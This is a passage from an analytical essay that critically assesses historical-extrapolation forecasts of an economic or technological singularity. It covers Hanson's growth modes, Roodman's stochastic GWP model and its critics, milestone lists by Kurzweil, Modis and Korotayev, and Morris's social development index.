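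His broad conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. If industry's doubling time is 15 years instead of 6.3, and the other CES values stay the same, the next mode doubles output every three weeks to three months, which is still far faster than any past growth. His assumption that the next speed-up will resemble the last ones is weaker. Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology. This could explain why a new mode does not start sooner, but not why it should be a hundred times faster than the one before. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* finds no very strong reason for the modes to follow any particular pattern, though it accepts the extrapolation as a reasonable best guess.

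### How much weight Hanson gives it

The forecast changed a good deal as Hanson revised the paper. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he expected a doubling time between one month and four years, perhaps within about 50 years. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (March 2000), he said he was basically predicting a singularity in the next century. In April he called this a "fantastic and radical prediction", perhaps worthy of further study. He had changed his equations and some of his prehistoric data in the meantime, but no new growth mode had appeared.

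The May version concluded that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, with a doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks. In the December abstract, Hanson (2000) wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode might appear, with a doubling time measured in days. In the passage quoted by Cold Takes, the conclusion now read "could see" and gave a doubling time of roughly two weeks or less. The forecast was therefore less confident, but the growth it predicted was slightly faster. The basic account, in which farming substituted for hunting and industry complemented farming, stayed the same.

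Hanson cautioned that the forecast holds only if the modes really are comparable, and that the economy may be close to limits that rule out faster growth. He also thought that similar predictions made before farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic. That is a fair reason not to reject the forecast for sounding absurd, but it doesn't make the forecast more likely than any other absurd-sounding one.

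In *The Great Cycle Rule*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson pairs each mode with a typical cycle: ice ages every 100,000 years for foragers, the rise and fall of empires over two to three centuries for farmers, and business cycles of about five years for industry. Each cycle, he says, lasts a quarter to a third of its mode's doubling time. In a new mode, the economy would then double in about a month and have a main cycle of about a week. Hanson calls these very rough guesses, but thinks it would be crazy to ignore such patterns.

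The rule is weaker than the growth model. By Hanson's round numbers, the ice-age cycle is 40% of the foragers' doubling time, which is outside his range. A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that some common cause would have to link the timing of ice ages to human population growth, and none is apparent. Another said the method cherry-picked coincidences. Hanson replied that he was reporting every big correlation he could see, but that doesn't rule out chance when there are only three cases.

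In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson looks for a test in prehistory. If hunting was a single mode, there should have been no revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago, though many archaeologists used to believe there was one. He cites finds of stone-pointed spears much older than expected and of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of later sites. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they don't favour growth modes over a hyperbola, because smooth acceleration would also produce a gradual approach to farming. One reader objected that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, because few people would remember it by the deadline.

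### Artificial intelligence and who would benefit

The growth modes do not show which technology would cause the next jump. Hanson mentions computers as a candidate, because hardware had doubled in power every one to two years for decades and some forecasters expected machines to replace most human labour from the mid-2020s. He also built an economic model of machine intelligence. In a passage that the same reader of Overcoming Bias quotes, world output grows by 4.3% a year without machine intelligence and by 45% with it, doubling every 18 months. That is nearly forty times slower than the two-week doubling he extrapolated from history.

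Hanson has kept the historical argument alongside his later work on AI. He presents it in Fox Business' *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests About the Next*, from around the publication of *The Age of Em*, his book about a future economy run by software copies of human brains. He also seems fairly relaxed about human survival, judging by the title of a 2023 interview in George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, "AIs will be our kids, not our killers".

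The growth modes can't justify that optimism, because they describe only total output, not who benefits or whether people survive. The past jumps in Hanson's data did not always make people better off. In the CES model, farming raised world output about 200-fold, but De Long's estimates assume that income per person stayed close to subsistence for most of that time.

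## David Roodman's probability model of world output

Hanson split history into separate growth modes with a jump between them. The researcher David Roodman asked whether a single accelerating curve with random variation could account for the same history. He wrote his paper in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. The paper is the most careful statistical version of the argument that economic history points to a singularity, and its median date for infinite output is 2047.

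### One equation plus chance

The model adds two terms to the growth formula from the first section:

growth rate = *s* × GWP^*B* + *δ* + random shock

As before, *s* sets the pace and *B* measures how strongly growth depends on size. The new constant *δ* (delta) represents steady losses as tools wear out, people die and societies forget what they knew. In the preferred fit, *δ* is about 0.003% a year, so it matters only for very small economies.

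Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55. At that value, an economy ten times larger grows 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times faster, for example at 3.5% a year instead of 1%. Each tenfold increase therefore takes 28% as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the second takes 28, the third takes 8, and all the increases after the first take 39 years in total. With any *B* above zero, output would likewise go through infinitely many tenfold increases in a finite time.

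The shocks stand for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Each shock changes the size of the economy and therefore all its later growth, rather than only scattering the data around the curve. If someone invents the wheel a thousand years early, the economy becomes larger sooner and then grows faster. In an essay for Coefficient Giving, Roodman shows twenty simulated histories that start from the estimated output of 10,000 BCE. Output reaches infinity by 3000 BCE in one of them, and has not done so by 5000 CE in others.

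With shocks included, the model assigns probabilities to a range of possible outputs at each date instead of giving a single path. The mathematics is close to what financial economists use to price options, and it can handle the uneven gaps between historical data points. Roodman's first two values are 5,000 years apart and his last two only nine. He hoped the shocks would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but for an economy as large as today's they make almost no difference.

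### Why a larger economy might grow faster

Kremer explained hyperbolic growth by arguing that more people have more ideas. In Roodman's more general version, output is invested in everything that produces more output, including technology. The key property of technology is that many people can use one idea at once, which is not true of a plough or a field.

His essay works through a simple case. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output ninefold, from 4 to 36. In the next generation output rises 49-fold.

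Standard growth theory avoids this result by assumption. Robert Solow's 1956 model assumes that technology and the labour force grow at fixed rates that output can't affect, which holds the whole economy to a steady pace. Roodman finds that once output can affect every input, steady growth is almost impossible, and the economy either shrinks towards nothing or accelerates to infinity.

Growth can keep accelerating even if ideas become harder to find, because a richer economy can spend more on finding them. In Roodman's illustrative economy, acceleration stops only if each 1% improvement in technology makes the next one at least 9% more expensive. Adapting a study of US research, he estimates that the actual figure is about 3%. But the 9% threshold depends on his other assumptions, including that natural resources matter little to production. The theory shows that accelerating growth is not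 absurd, but it doesn't show that the world economy meets the conditions for it.

### Guesses behind the early figures

Roodman estimates past GWP by multiplying population by income per person. For 10,000 BCE, he takes a population of 4 million from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, which Hanson also used, and assumes an income of $400 per person a year in 1990 dollars, roughly enough to survive. That gives $1.6 billion, compared with $73.6 trillion in 2019. He uses income estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and for later dates.

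Between those early dates, he assumes that income rose and fell with population. This is probably wrong for the fourteenth century. In his series, world income per person falls from $551 to $541, but historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death.

The preferred series has 36 values, 21 of them for dates before 1500. The oldest get about a third of the weight of modern ones, because a database built for climate research puts their uncertainty at ±100%. Roodman repeated the fit twice, once with the early figures raised by a factor of up to 2.7 and once with them lowered by as much. The median date moved only to 2043 and 2050, so the result does not depend much on whether the early figures are all too high or all too low. Errors that differ from one date to the next are a bigger concern, because they could create a false acceleration or hide a real one, and these two runs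 don't test for them.

### How the date moves with the data

In the preferred fit, *B* is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, and the median explosion year is 2047 with a standard error of eight years. If the equation is right, shocks of the estimated size would almost never push an economy as large as that of 2019 into permanent decline, so the probability that output never goes to infinity is about 10⁻⁶⁹. This figure leaves out the chance that the equation is wrong, which is the main reason for doubt.

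Roodman also fitted the model to other versions of the data:

| Data | *B* | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, one value per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, yearly values after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, one value per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, yearly values after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
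| World population only | 0.56 | 2175 |
| World income per person | 1.70 | 2028 |
| Income per person in France | 0.95 | 2065 |
| Preferred GWP series, stopped in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's GWP series, stopped in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

All the estimates of *B* are above zero, but the dates differ by far more than the preferred fit's standard error suggests. Switching between yearly and ten-yearly figures after 1950 moves the date by 26 years. Roodman prefers ten-yearly figures because yearly ones may include short swings around a trend, which would make *B* look too low. His choice is reasonable, but it removes 62 observations from the period with the best data, when growth has been unusually steady.

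The two fits to income per person deserve little weight because their median history, simulated from the earliest data, reaches infinity before 6600 BCE. The population fit gives a much later date than the GWP fit because its data include the fall in birth rates that stopped population from following the 1960 curve.

When Roodman includes the three oldest values along with the yearly figures, the model gives a 98% probability that an economy starting from the output of 1 million BCE would never take off. In the preferred fit, which starts in 10,000 BCE, the corresponding probability is less than one in a billion. He suggests that people could be the survivors of an improbable history, or that a single equation can't cover the time before and after language. The second explanation seems more likely, and it's one of his reasons for starting in 10,000 BCE. But farming and industry may also have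 changed how growth worked, and the preferred fit uses the same constants throughout.

With data through 2000, the model gives a median date of 2031 for output reaching infinity. Adding data through 2019 moves the median to 2047, so infinity was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019. With De Long's figures, the median date has already passed. This alone does not refute the model, because half of the simulated histories explode after the median.

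### Forecasting each period from the ones before

Roodman also checked how well the model would have predicted each value from earlier data alone. To forecast 1820, for example, he fitted it to the years up to 1700 and simulated 10,000 histories from there. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of those simulations. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to forecast them included some of the industrial revolution. Values since 1960 were low relative to the forecasts, and Roodman singles out the four from 1990 to 2019 in his essay for Coefficient Giving.

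If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly and in no particular order. A run of high values followed by a run of low ones means the errors are correlated. Roodman's formal test on the preferred fit shows the same problem, with a *p*-value of 0.007. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. This is only partly an out-of-sample test, because he knew the whole history when he chose the equation.

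The growth rates show the same problem. The next table uses the constants from the preferred fit and leaves out the shocks. The middle column gives the equation's growth rate at the start and end of each period, and the last column gives average growth in Roodman's data.

| Period | Equation, per year | Actual, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.16–0.20% | 0.04% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.40–0.56% | 0.52% |
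| 1870–1913 | 0.7–1.2% | 2.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2–2.8% | 5.0% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1–4.9% | 3.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0–7.1% | 3.6% |

With these constants, which take the whole series into account, the shortfall begins later than in Roodman's check. But actual growth still peaked in the 1960s and then slowed, while the equation requires it to keep rising. The population curve of 1960 failed in the same way.

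### Growth since 2019

The years after 2019 are a short out-of-sample test of the model. According to the International Monetary Fund, world output fell by about 3% in 2020, grew by more than 6% in 2021 and has since grown by a little over 3% a year. By 2025 it was about 18% larger than in 2019. On the model's median path, it would have been about 54% larger and growing at close to 8% a year, with the growth rate still rising.

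The model is consistent with this gap only because its shocks are so large. With the fitted constants, a typical shock to an economy the size of today's changes growth by about ten percentage points in a year. Between 1950 and 2019, growth in Roodman's data stayed between −0.8% and 7.3%. He warns that the shocks may be the wrong size, because he chose their form partly to make the equations solvable.

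Because the model allows such large swings, about one in six simulated histories has output as low as the actual 2025 figure. If growth stays at 3% a year until 2035, only about one in twenty will have output as low as the actual figure for that year. The forecast is therefore testable, but strong evidence against it may not arrive until about a decade before the median explosion date.

### Explosion or collapse

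Roodman does not expect infinite output. He thinks an equation that reaches infinity has left out something that starts to matter as growth speeds up. One candidate is the time inventions take to spread, which could let output become enormous but not infinite. Another is the limited rate at which the sun and the earth's interior supply energy. People would also change how they save, consume and invest if growth became very fast, but the model keeps these choices fixed.

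To explore the second of these, he added natural resources to the simulated economy. They renew themselves by 0.1% a year, and production uses them up. Adding them makes the take-off come about a thousand years earlier. But once output soars, it depletes them much faster than they can recover, and the same feedback that caused the explosion drives output down to zero.

Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the human system is unstable, and doesn't rule out that AI could cause a collapse as well as a boom. But he chose the settings for the resource simulation by hand rather than fitting them to history, so the simulation doesn't give a probability of collapse.

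Even "unstable" may be too strong a word for the data. The model is unstable if *B* is above zero, and the evidence for a positive *B* comes from the long acceleration up to the twentieth century. The decades since the 1960s look more stable than the model predicts.

### Garfinkel's objections

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel had mostly written his critique, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), before Roodman's paper appeared. He examines the claim that growth had been speeding up in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began, and finds very little evidence for it. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but that could have been a single transition rather than the latest part of a long trend.

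Garfinkel thinks most of the earlier data are too unreliable to settle the question. The estimates Kremer used for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence, including studies that roughly estimate population from the number of radiocarbon-dated finds. These suggest that growth surged in different regions at different times, often when intensive farming began there. He gives about a one-in-three chance that such studies can't help decide between the two views at all.

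Each surge in growth could have had a different cause. Garfinkel suggests that human evolution may have driven much of the growth among foragers, while farmers cleared land, bred better crops and acquired draught animals. Industrial economies have fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. He finds it hard to believe that one equation with fixed constants could describe growth in all three periods.

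As an example of a separate cause, he describes the economic historian Robert Allen's account of industrialisation in England, in which high wages from trade and cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines. This explanation does not depend on any acceleration in the preceding thousand years, and it gives little reason to expect another acceleration unless similar conditions arise again.

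### Roodman's and Christiano's replies

Roodman's reply to Garfinkel accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes and that all of them may be in the past. But he points out that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether *B* equals 1, as Kremer's theory implies. A singularity only requires *B* to be above zero, so the curve still reaches infinity at Roodman's estimate of 0.55. Garfinkel agreed. When he fitted a similar formula to population data up to 1700, he got a range for *B* of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes zero, which would mean steady exponential growth, and ends just below Roodman's estimate. Garfinkel puts little weight on the result because the data are so poor.

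Roodman also complains that critics rarely say how large or how regular the errors in their rival models should be. Any curve fits any data if its author can attribute every difference to unexplained error. A proper model has to describe its errors in advance. If the errors are assumed to be independent of one another, for instance, a long run of misses in one direction counts against the model.

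Garfinkel also accepted this, and it is a good reason to prefer Roodman's method to comparing curves by eye. But Roodman's own model fails the test, since its errors come in runs. Everyone can see where it fails, which is an advantage but doesn't make its forecast more accurate than a less precise account of separate transitions.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also replied, and his exchange with Garfinkel shows how much the evidence for acceleration depends on the population estimate for year 1. If population grew fivefold between about year 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced about 13,000-fold growth in the previous 10,000 years. Nobody thinks it grew that much, so growth must have been slower before year 1 than after. But if the usual estimate for year 1 is too low, and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about hundredfold growth before year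 1. Roodman's series has 42-fold growth over that period, so most of the acceleration disappears. Christiano thinks an error of this size is quite possible, and that it would remove the main evidence for acceleration between the start of farming and 1500.

He still prefers continuous acceleration. He argues that without good early data, people should fall back on the simpler theory, and one noisy curve is simpler than three exponentials with two jumps. He also notes that growth has increased fairly continuously since 1500, where the data are best. Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting several centuries would look the same, especially since maize and potatoes from the Americas raised population in that period. Garfinkel seems right on this point, because the record since 1500 contains one long acceleration followed by a slowdown, and we can't tell from a single acceleration whether accelerations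 normally continue.

Christiano and Garfinkel are closer on the forecast than on the history. Christiano says that growth models lead him only to "maybe, maybe not" on whether growth will take off soon. He uses them mainly to argue against the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. Garfinkel says that if growth has already jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50%. Neither gives a date, so their views are more cautious than Roodman's 2047 but harder to test.

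Roodman also argues for taking the model seriously despite its faults, because it gives such high probabilities to enormous output that anyone who gives it even a little weight should consider extreme futures more likely than before. They should, but how much more likely depends on how much weight the model deserves. In the strongest form of the argument, expected future output is infinite, but only because of outcomes that Roodman himself considers impossible.

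### Productivity that grows by constant amounts

Recent data raise a different problem, because growth may be slower than exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) argues that total factor productivity (TFP) grows by a roughly constant amount, rather than by the roughly constant percentage that economists usually assume. TFP is the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital doesn't explain, and economists usually treat it as a measure of technology.

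If US productivity in 1947 counts as 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since then. That gain was 2.5% growth at the start, but only 1.25% after 40 years, when productivity had doubled, and 1% after 60 years. On this pattern, the well-known slowdown in US productivity growth was to be expected. When fitted to data from 1947–1983 and extended to 2019, a model with constant yearly gains predicted the later figures well, while one with constant percentage growth predicted figures that were too high.

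They also compared the models over a longer period, using US data from 1890 to 2022. They started with 90% confidence in the exponential model and adjusted it according to how well each model had predicted productivity ten years ahead. The evidence was inconclusive until the 1960s, but by 2022 nearly all their confidence had shifted to the model in which productivity grows by constant amounts. That model also predicted better in most of the 23 countries they studied. The exponential model's ten-year errors were 30% to 60% larger.

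This is far from a curve that reaches infinity. In Roodman's notation, constant yearly amounts correspond to a *B* of −1, so the growth rate halves whenever productivity doubles. The two estimates of *B* don't directly contradict each other, because Roodman's is for GWP, which depends on the number of people and machines as well as on TFP. Jones and colleagues also compare only two models, neither of them Roodman's. But if productivity since 1890 has curved upwards too little for an exponential, the data give even less support to a steeper curve.

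GWP would follow Roodman's curve from here only if productivity departed from its pattern of the past 90 years, or if labour and capital grew much faster than they do now. AI might cause either change if it could do research or replace workers on a large scale, but predicting this would require a forecast about AI rather than an extension of the recent trend.

The additive model is no safer to extrapolate over long periods. The yearly gain in US productivity began to rise around 1930 and had roughly tripled by 1950. The authors connect the change with the large-scale use of several new technologies. Neither of their models predicted the increase, and both forecasts for the 1950s were much too low.

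## Milestone lists and Ian Morris's index of social development

Models of growth start from quantities that exist independently of the modeler, such as people and output. Other forecasters first had to decide what mattered in history. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the physicist Theodore Modis and several later authors listed turning points since the Big Bang and measured the time between them. The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris scored societies on their development.

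### Shrinking gaps between milestones

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil combined fifteen lists of major events in evolution and history, from sources such as the astronomer Carl Sagan and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, on logarithmic scales. The points fell close to a straight line, with events coming closer together towards the present. Kurzweil took this as evidence that evolution and technology belong to one accelerating process, and expected a singularity in about 2045.

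Much of the data came from Modis, who drew a different conclusion from it. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he pooled 302 dates from thirteen lists and reduced them to 28 "canonical" milestones, each marking a cluster of dates. The table shows five of them.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 1.9 billion years | 48% |
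| Cambrian explosion, first land plants | 430 million | 220 million years | 51% |
| First cities | 11,000 | 6,093 years | 55% |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 316 years | 59% |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 years | 90% |

To turn gaps into amounts of change, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all 28 milestones are equally important, so the change is 1 divided by the gap. By this rule, the transistor and its contemporaries brought seven times as much change as the Renaissance, because the next milestone came after 45 years rather than 316. But the rule uses only dates. Since it defines a long gap as little change, the data can't show whether change really was slow.

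He fitted two curves to the result. In the exponential fit, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before, so each gap is 47% as long. Infinitely many such gaps fit into a finite time, as with the doubling times in the hyperbolic economy of the first section. In the logistic fit, the change per milestone rises to a peak and then falls, so the gaps eventually lengthen again. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, gives these dates for the next milestones after the Internet:

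| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

The logistic dates in the 2002 article are about five years later, apparently because he counted from 2000 there and from the last milestone, in 1995, here.

Modis preferred the logistic curve, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential. Each figure appears to be the chance of a misfit at least as large as the one he found if that curve is right, not the probability that the curve is right. Neither is low enough to reject a curve. The two curves also differ most at the recent end, where the data are thinnest. Nearly all the lists neglected the twentieth century, so he added a list of his own. He also concluded from the symmetry of the logistic curve that the universe is about halfway through its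 life, but 28 dates are weak evidence for that.

### Checking the dates

The exponential forecast has failed. It required a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change within a year after that. In an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis notes that none of the first three milestones it predicted appeared. The smartphone could be counted as one, but nobody could identify developments as important as the transistor occurring every six days.

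The logistic forecast is harder to judge. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as the latest milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast. AI is a reasonable choice, but Modis made the forecast and also decided what fulfilled it and when. If the Internet's milestone was in 1995, the gap between the two was 28 years. That is closer to the 38 years from the logistic fit than to the 14 from the exponential, but still much shorter than the previous gap of 45 years.

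Modis has also moved the predicted slowdown later. In 2002, he put the peak of change at about 1990 and thought the decline had begun. For the 2025 paper, he refitted the curve to 14 milestones since the domestication of fire. He used 128 dates, 25 of which ChatGPT supplied for him to check and edit. The peak now falls just before the arrival of AI, and he expects the next milestone in about 2050–2052. Modis (2026) wrote that the rise in novelty "may soon begin slowing". Because the peak stays close to the present each time he fits the curve, it is weak evidence that a decline is coming.

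The ceiling of an S-curve is hard to estimate, even when the quantity is easy to count. Modis argued in 2012 that all natural growth follows S-curves and that Internet use had already levelled off in rich countries. He put the ceiling at 72% of people in the United States and not much above 67% in the European Union. About nine in ten people in both places now use the Internet. The share had to stop rising somewhere, since it can't exceed 100%, but he could not work out where from the early part of the curve.

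### Korotayev's slowdown

The social scientist Andrey Korotayev used the same milestones to calculate a singular date, but he doesn't expect a singularity. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, converted each gap into a rate, the number of milestones per year. For the list that Kurzweil had taken from Modis, the best fit was:

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

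In 1829, with 200 years to go, this gives about one milestone per century. In the year 29, with 2,000 years to go, it gives about one per millennium. In 2029 the rate is infinite. Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for calling such a curve exponential rather than hyperbolic, but both words can apply. If each gap is about half as long as the last, the rate of milestones grows exponentially with the number of milestones passed and hyperbolically with time.

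Korotayev then repeated the analysis with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had worked independently of Modis and used none of the same sources. Panov's 20 turning points include the end of the dinosaurs, the first states and the information revolution. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date on both lists. Yet the best-fitting equation was almost identical to the one for Modis's list, with a singular date of 2027, and each equation accounted for about 99.9% of the variation in its data. Korotayev has many complaints about how both men chose and dated their events, and says he took their work seriously only because of this agreement.

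The agreement is less striking than it looks. The rates range from one milestone in billions of years to one in a few decades, and across such a range almost any list with shrinking gaps looks like a smooth curve. Even if each gap were a random share, between 35% and 90%, of the time left before the singular date, the same equation would still account for about 99.8% of the variation. The two lists draw on different sources but share a starting point, because both authors looked back from the first years of this century. The date also depends on the method. Korotayev reports that Panov's own calculation from his list gave 2004.

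Korotayev takes the late 2020s as a turning point after which change slows down. His main reason is that world population followed a hyperbolic curve with almost the same singular date, but departed from it decades before that date. He thinks the broader slowdown has begun too. This is plausible, but it rests on an analogy with population, since the fitted equation contains no slowdown. *The Singularity Is Near* and Korotayev's article draw opposite forecasts from the same list. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* likewise describes Modis's data as fitting either half a logistic curve or a run-up to a singularity.

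### Do the gaps come from history or from memory?

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed his own convergence date, 2040, and then gave a good reason to distrust it. His paper *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* counts back from 2040 in human lifetimes of 80 years, doubling the distance each time. He places the first commercial computers and spacecraft one lifetime before 2040, electricity and modern chemistry two lifetimes before, the first steam engines four, the invention of writing 64, and the spread of modern humans out of Africa 512. He allows each date an error of about 10%.

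The pattern implies further revolutions in about 2020 and 2030. He had already predicted from the history of computing that the next radical change would come by 2015, 25 years after the World Wide Web. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, spread in the 2010s and could match either the 2015 or the 2020 prediction. But he had not said what would count as a match, and when a radical change is predicted every few years, some development will usually seem to fit. *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) raises the possibility that self-improving programs could start a runaway evolution of "superminds" in about 2030.

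Schmidhuber points out that he was born in 1963 and would very much like to see the convergence, a wish that may lead him to notice events that fit and ignore others. Kurzweil's historians are all modern too. A historian in 1525 might have listed printing in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and predicted that history would converge in about 1540.

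He suggests that people and history books may give equal space to ever longer periods further back. A list made this way has shrinking gaps even if events come at a steady rate. Suppose exactly one notable thing happens in a village every year. A chronicler writing in 2000 records eleven events, from 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 years ago. The gaps between them shrink from 512 years to 256 and eventually to one. Anyone who extends the pattern will conclude that the village's history converges in 2000. A list made by the same rule in 1500 would have converged in 1500.

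Modis gives a similar explanation in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anybody would know of either in a thousand years. He writes that if events lose importance merely by becoming distant, this alone could produce the exponential pattern.

Modis's method may add to the effect. To find the canonical milestones, he sorted the dates into time intervals that get longer further back, each chosen to contain one cluster. This tends to produce one milestone per interval, and therefore wider gaps between older milestones. He also noticed that Sagan, whose list compresses the history of the universe into one calendar year, seemed in places to supply an event for each calendar unit rather than choose the most important events.

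Population and output did grow much faster after 1700 than before, and the evidence for that doesn't depend on which events people find memorable. But a milestone list would look much the same with or without acceleration, so it can add little to that evidence. The date it gives for a singularity may reflect when the author was writing more than what comes next.

### Morris's four scores

Morris avoided some of these problems by scoring societies at regular dates instead of choosing events. In *Why the West Rules—for Now* (2010), he compared the most developed parts of the West and the East from the end of the last ice age to 2000. He defined the West as all the societies descended from the first farmers of south-west Asia, including Rome and the modern United States, and the East as those descended from the first farmers of China. He explained the data and methods more fully in *The Measure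 of Civilization* (2013).

Social development, as Morris defines it, is roughly a society's ability to get things done. His index has four components:

- energy capture, the energy each person uses per day in food, fuel and raw materials
- organisation, for which he uses the population of the largest city
- war-making capacity
- information technology, which combines literacy with the speed and reach of communication

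The leading region in 2000 receives 250 points for each component, and all other scores are proportional to that. The US figure for energy in 2000 was about 228,000 kilocalories per person per day, so 1,000 kilocalories are worth about 1.1 points. Tokyo, with nearly 27 million people, earns the full 250 points for city size, so a city of one million earns about nine. The table gives approximate scores for the West.

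| Component | Rome, first century | West, 1900 | West, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | 34 | 101 | 250 |
| Largest city | 9 | 62 | 156 |
| War-making | 0.1 | 5 | 250 |
| Information technology | under 0.1 | 3 | 250 |
| Total | about 43 | about 171 | 906 |

Records give at least rough figures for city sizes and modern energy use. For war-making and information technology, Morris had to judge how many times more powerful a modern army is than an older one, or electronic media than the telegraph. He set the Western score for 2000 at least 50 times higher than the score for 1900 on both. These two components account for about two-thirds of the points the West gained in the twentieth century, so the steepest part of his curve depends mostly on his judgement.

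### The ceiling at 43 points

Rome reached about 43 points in the first century and then declined. Song China reached almost the same score around 1100 and also declined. Morris concludes that farming societies faced a hard limit, because plants, animals and human muscle can supply only so much energy. He also thinks that development creates the forces that undermine it. Growing societies strain their resources and draw in migrants and diseases, and five dangers tend to arrive together: climate change, famine, migration, epidemics and state failure.

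In the eighteenth century the West approached the ceiling again, and coal and steam power allowed it to pass. The index therefore contains two declines and one escape, too few cases to estimate how often a society at a ceiling gets past it. The escape also depended on a new source of energy that nobody could have predicted from the earlier scores.

Even the match between Rome and Song China is less certain than it seems. War-making and information technology contribute almost nothing to either score, and Morris gives both capitals about a million people. The match therefore depends on his estimates of energy use, about 31,000 kilocalories per person a day for Rome and slightly less for China. The energy historians Vaclav Smil and Paolo Malanima give much lower estimates for Rome, partly because Morris counts more kinds of energy. If his Roman figure were a quarter too high and the Chinese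 one correct, Rome would have peaked at about 36 points, and there would be no common ceiling to explain.

### "Singularity" or "Nightfall"

Morris extended the twentieth-century growth of the East and the West into the future. On this projection, the East catches up with the West in 2103, when both have more than 5,000 points. If those points were spread evenly over the four components, there would be a city of over 130 million people, and energy use would be five times the US level of 2000.

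The 2103 date depends on extending percentage growth rates. Between 1900 and 2000, the East's score rose about eightfold, from 71 points to 565, while the West's rose just over fivefold, so the East was catching up in percentage terms. But the West gained more points, about 735 against 494. If both regions kept adding points at those rates, the East would fall further behind every year and 2103 would have no significance. A single century of scores isn't enough to decide between constant and exponential growth.

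Morris reasons that a rise of more than 4,000 points in the century to 2103, after about 900 in all the time since the ice age, would have to transform human beings themselves, not just make them richer. He borrows Kurzweil's term "Singularity" for this outcome, in which people merge with their machines. The alternative, which he calls "Nightfall" after a story by Isaac Asimov, is that the old dangers return in a globally connected world with nuclear weapons. He finds it hard to see how anything in between could work.

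The index doesn't support such a stark choice. The old ceiling became visible only after two societies had fallen back from it, so the index doesn't show where a new one might be, or whether one exists. Neither society suffered anything like Nightfall. By Morris's scores, the West lost about a third of its points over roughly six centuries after Rome's peak, and China's decline was smaller. A slow partial decline, or a long period near the same level, is therefore at least as good a reading of the precedents. Morris can answer that nuclear weapons and global connections make a limited collapse less likely now. That may be true, but the argument rests on present conditions, and one could make it without the index.

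Morris sorts the objections to his index into four groups. Some critics think that scoring societies is dehumanising, and he replies that the scores are not moral judgements. Others think that social development is the wrong thing to measure, and he asks them to show that another measure explains more. A third group would choose different components, but he argues that these would mostly rise and fall with the ones he has. A fourth group disputes the facts. He concedes that there must be errors, but finds that raising all of one region's scores by 10% and lowering all of the other's leaves the broad history unchanged.

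These are fair answers for a historian who wants to know roughly when one region led the other, but they help the forecast much less. Moving every score in a region together doesn't test errors that affect only some periods or some traits, such as Rome but not the modern West, or war-making but not cities. Those are the errors that could remove the ceiling or flatten the recent rise.

Morris comes closest to giving a probability when he writes that everything must go right for the Singularity to happen, that one thing going wrong would be enough for Nightfall, and that the odds look bad, but he gives no figure for either outcome. His only exact date, 2103, is when the East would catch up with the West, so reaching that year without a Singularity or a Nightfall would not clearly prove him wrong.

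## Peter Turchin's forecast of instability for 2010–2020

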